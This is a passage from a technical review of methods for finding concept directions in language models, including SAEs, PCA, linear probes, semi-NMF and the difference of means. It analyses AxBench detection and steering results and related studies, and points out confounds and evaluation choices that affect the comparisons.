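| Linear probe | trains on both classes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
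| ReFT-r1 | trains one vector to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | none | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, atom chosen with labels | picks the atom with the highest AUC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | trains on both classes | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, atom chosen by description | none | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA, first component | fits only texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

### A good atom with a poor description

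The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers chose the atom. If an atom is simply on or off, and is on for a share r of the texts with the concept and a share f of the others, its AUC is

0.5 + (r − f)/2.

An AUC of 0.695 then corresponds to a difference of only 39 percentage points between the two groups. Using the labelled texts to choose the atom raises the difference to 83 points and closes 90% of the gap between the SAE and the difference of means. Chance matches can't explain this, because the test texts were not used to choose the atom.

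The lower figure therefore largely reflects the automatic descriptions, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge often focus on individual words and miss broader ideas. The 0.917 figure is more useful for judging recovery because it comes from matching atoms to labels, as in Beattie and colleagues' test. It is only 0.025 below the figure for the difference of means.

But the choice of concepts favours the SAEs. Every concept began as the description of an atom, so a concept the SAE had missed was unlikely to enter the test. AxBench therefore can't show what share of text concepts an SAE finds. The SAEs for the smaller Gemma came from its base version, while the test used the version trained to follow instructions. This disadvantage seems to have mattered less, since atoms chosen by description did better on the smaller model (0.735 and 0.755) than on the larger one (0.631 and 0.659).

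### One principal component per concept

Wu and colleagues call PCA unsupervised, but they fitted it separately for each concept, using only texts that contained the concept. They subtracted the mean of those texts, which removes what the texts share, and kept the first component. The concept can still vary because some tokens express it more than others, but the first component captures it only if this variation is larger than any other variation between the tokens. Adding the texts without the concept made no significant difference.

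Components that pointed away from their concepts also lowered PCA's average AUC, because they scored below 0.5. The comparison must have counted signs, since two gradient-based methods in it had average AUCs of 0.43 and 0.25, and ignoring signs would have kept every AUC at or above 0.5. Linear artificial tomography, which applies PCA to the differences between random pairs of embeddings, did slightly better than PCA, with an average of 0.712.

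The SAE was scored on its best atom out of thousands, but PCA only on its first component. A closer comparison would fit PCA once to a large, varied collection of texts and use the labels to choose among all its components. PCA's score of 0.652 shows that the direction of greatest variance is usually a poor detector, but a lower component might still match the concept.

### Clues that are not the concept

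A classifier that only counts words reached an AUC of 0.914, almost as high as the best SAE atom. Many of the concepts must therefore be easy to recognise from vocabulary alone, and the way the researchers produced the texts added other clues. All the texts with a concept belonged to its genre (prose, code or mathematics), while the ordinary texts without it were 70% prose, 15% code and 15% mathematics.

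Suppose that the concept is a kind of programming error, and that a direction detects only whether a text is code. The texts with the concept would outrank 85% of the ordinary negatives and tie with the other 15%, giving an AUC of

0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925.

The hard negatives may lower this figure, but a direction could still score well without representing the error. It could also pick up on which model wrote a text, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives. Supervised methods can learn such differences from the training texts, and choosing an SAE atom with labels can also exploit them, but choosing one by its description cannot.

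The methods' ranking by F1 changed little when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives to the balanced data, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept.

### Directions that detect but do not steer

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means, but its steering score was less than half that of the difference of means and slightly below PCA's. Using labels to choose the SAE atom greatly improved detection but not steering.

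A probe can separate two classes without pointing in the concept's direction, like the tilted PCA axis that ranked red objects first. Training may tilt the probe away from unrelated variation. If a concept adds (1, 0) to an embedding and unrelated variation runs along (1, 1), the direction (1, −1)/√2 separates the classes perfectly, but its cosine with the concept's direction is 0.71. If the unrelated variation is the same in both classes, the difference of their means is exactly (1, 0).

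Steering can therefore help distinguish between two directions that detect a concept equally well. But a high steering score doesn't prove that a vector is the concept's true direction. ReFT-r1 steers more than twice as well as the difference of means, partly because its training directly rewards producing texts that contain the concept. A vector could meet that goal by making a few words typical of the concept more likely.

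In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) repeated the steering test on the larger Gemma. With 100 random SAE atoms and their original descriptions, their results were close to those in AxBench. They then relabeled the atoms using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched an atom to a tag when the share of a post's tokens that activated the atom predicted the tag well. After removing rare tags and atoms with little influence on the output, they kept the 50 best pairs.

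On several forums, the relabelled atoms steered about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 for the SAEs and 1.07 for prompting. The relabelled atoms still did worse than prompting.

Part of the improvement probably came from easier concepts, since prompting also did better with the new labels. Keeping only the best pairs selects concepts that the SAE represents well, so the result isn't comparable with an average over 500 concepts chosen in advance. It shows that some SAE atoms control familiar topics, but not how many topics lack such an atom. The selected atoms also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions, so better labels were not the only cause of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen did not repeat the detection test, so their results don't change the AUCs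 in AxBench.

### Semi-NMF on neurons

All the directions in AxBench came from a model's embeddings. Shafran and colleagues instead studied the neurons of the MLP layers. An MLP layer computes thousands of neuron values for each token, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the embedding in proportion to its value. The researchers applied semi-NMF to these values, so each atom is a group of neurons that tend to be active together. They kept only the largest 1% of entries in each atom, or 5% for the small model GPT-2.

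They trained on only 200 sentences. They picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions of SAE atoms, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. From these sentences, semi-NMF extracted 100 to 400 atoms per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. The factorisation did not use the concept labels, but the labels had determined what the sentences were about.

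To test detection, GPT-4o-mini described each atom from the tokens with the largest weights for it. It then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five on unrelated topics. The score was

log(average peak cosine in fitting sentences / average peak cosine in unrelated sentences),

where the peak is the highest cosine between the atom and any token in a sentence. More than 75% of the semi-NMF atoms had a positive score. On Llama, the average was 2.99 in the first layer and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, the typical ratios are about 20 and 1.6.

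Semi-NMF scored about as well as, or better than, random samples of 100 atoms from large public SAEs, and better than 100-atom SAEs trained on the same sentences. The researchers did not test the difference of means on detection. A low cosine on unrelated sentences raises the score more than a high cosine on fitting ones. Cosines of 0.10 on fitting sentences and 0.01 on unrelated ones give a score of 2.3, while cosines of 0.8 and 0.4 give only 0.7.

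The bigger problem for measuring recovery is that the evaluation tested each atom only against its own description. It did not measure how many of the 20 known concepts in the training sentences had a matching atom.

The researchers used the difference of means only in the steering test, computing it from 72 sentences with each concept and 72 without. They added each direction at seven strengths and with both signs while the model continued the words "I think that", and kept the best result. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs at every layer tested and often matched or beat the difference of means. Semi-NMF's average scores on Llama were still low, between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2.

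In later layers, the researchers based the descriptions on the words that a direction makes most or least likely. If a direction makes football words more likely, its description would be about football, so its success in steering towards football partly follows from how the description was chosen. The study left out PCA and ICA because earlier work had found that they steer worse than SAEs.

### Why a small factorisation can beat a general SAE

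A public SAE has to represent whatever appears in a huge collection of text. Many of its atoms stand for narrow patterns that are hard to describe, and a random sample of 100 will include some. Semi-NMF was fitted to 200 sentences on a few clear topics, so the most active tokens for an atom were likely to have an obvious theme. GPT-4o-mini also wrote both the training and the test sentences from similar instructions.

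Few topics also mean few combinations. Suppose the nine coloured shapes are reduced to red spheres, green cubes and blue cylinders. Three composite atoms can then reconstruct everything, and "red spheres" accurately describes one of them. This atom would score very well against test images without any coloured shapes. Only a red cube or a green sphere would show that the atom represents neither "red" nor "sphere" alone. The unrelated sentences in this study are similarly easy negatives, whereas the hard negatives in AxBench at least test related meanings.

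The small SAEs were trained on the same sentences and had the same number of atoms as semi-NMF, so comparing the two should have removed these advantages. But 200 sentences are very little data for an SAE. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 small SAEs and found the results unstable, with some too dense and others full of atoms that were never active. Semi-NMF has no encoder to train. The comparison supports using semi-NMF on small datasets, but it doesn't show which method would recover more concepts from large ones. The researchers left factorisations with thousands of atoms to future work.

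The 1% limit could also help determine the atoms, which ordinary semi-NMF leaves largely undetermined. A mixture of two atoms that use different neurons needs up to twice as many non-zero entries, so a strict limit should discourage mixtures. The evidence for this is weak. Raising the limit to 10% on Llama lowered the average detection score over six layers only from 1.70 to 1.61, and the average steering score over five layers from 0.29 to 0.22. Starting from k-means, a singular value decomposition or random numbers also gave similar average detection scores, but the atoms could still have differed.

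Another experiment, on days of the week, comes closer to testing known concepts. Semi-NMF found an atom for each day, and the seven atoms shared a core of neurons. When Shafran and colleagues amplified this core in GPT-2 Large, the scores the model converts into word probabilities rose by 4.7 to 6.0 for all seven days. Amplifying the neurons unique to one day raised that day's score and lowered most of the others. For example, amplifying the neurons unique to Thursday raised Thursday's score by 4.5 and lowered Saturday's by 1.7, but it also raised Wednesday's by 0.6.

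This pattern resembles an additive attribute, with one part for "day of the week" and another for the particular day. The coloured shapes have no equivalent of the first part, because every object has a colour and centring removes what all objects share. In text, the first part can remain after centring because most sentences mention no weekday.

### From token scores to a score for the whole text

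Labels usually apply to a whole text or image, while a language model has an embedding for every token. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* shows how much concept detection depends on the way researchers combine the token scores. It tests supervised vectors (class means and linear separators) and unsupervised ones (k-means centres, separators fitted to clusters, and SAE atoms). For each labelled concept, the researchers chose the layer and threshold with the highest F1 on validation data, so even the tests of unsupervised vectors used labels to make these choices.

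These are the test F1 scores for linear separators on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that accepts both images and text. The first three datasets contain images and the other three contain text:

| Dataset | Mean over tokens | Summary token | Highest token | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
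| PERSUADE | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| El Capitan | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| GoEmotions | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Taking the highest token score worked best on every dataset, by a margin of 0.06 to 0.14 over the next best option. On OpenSurfaces, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside a labelled region scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. An average over all tokens therefore includes many with little sign of the concept.

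The advantage of the highest token also held for the unsupervised vectors. SAE atoms were a partial exception. Their detection scores remained competitive but hardly depended on how small a share of the highest activations the researchers used, probably because SAE training already makes most activations zero. The main results cover only linear separators, so they don't show how far k-means or SAEs fall behind supervised vectors.

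They do suggest caution with small gaps in other comparisons. Wu and colleagues describe their score for a text as the maximum over its tokens in one place and the mean in another. The choice should matter less for a sparse SAE atom, because a text where the atom is active on even one token ranks above every text where it is never active, by either score. A PCA component or a difference of means gives every token a non-zero score, so averaging can hide a few strong tokens among many weak ones. On COCO, switching from the mean to the highest token changed F1 by 0.16 with the same kind of concept vector.
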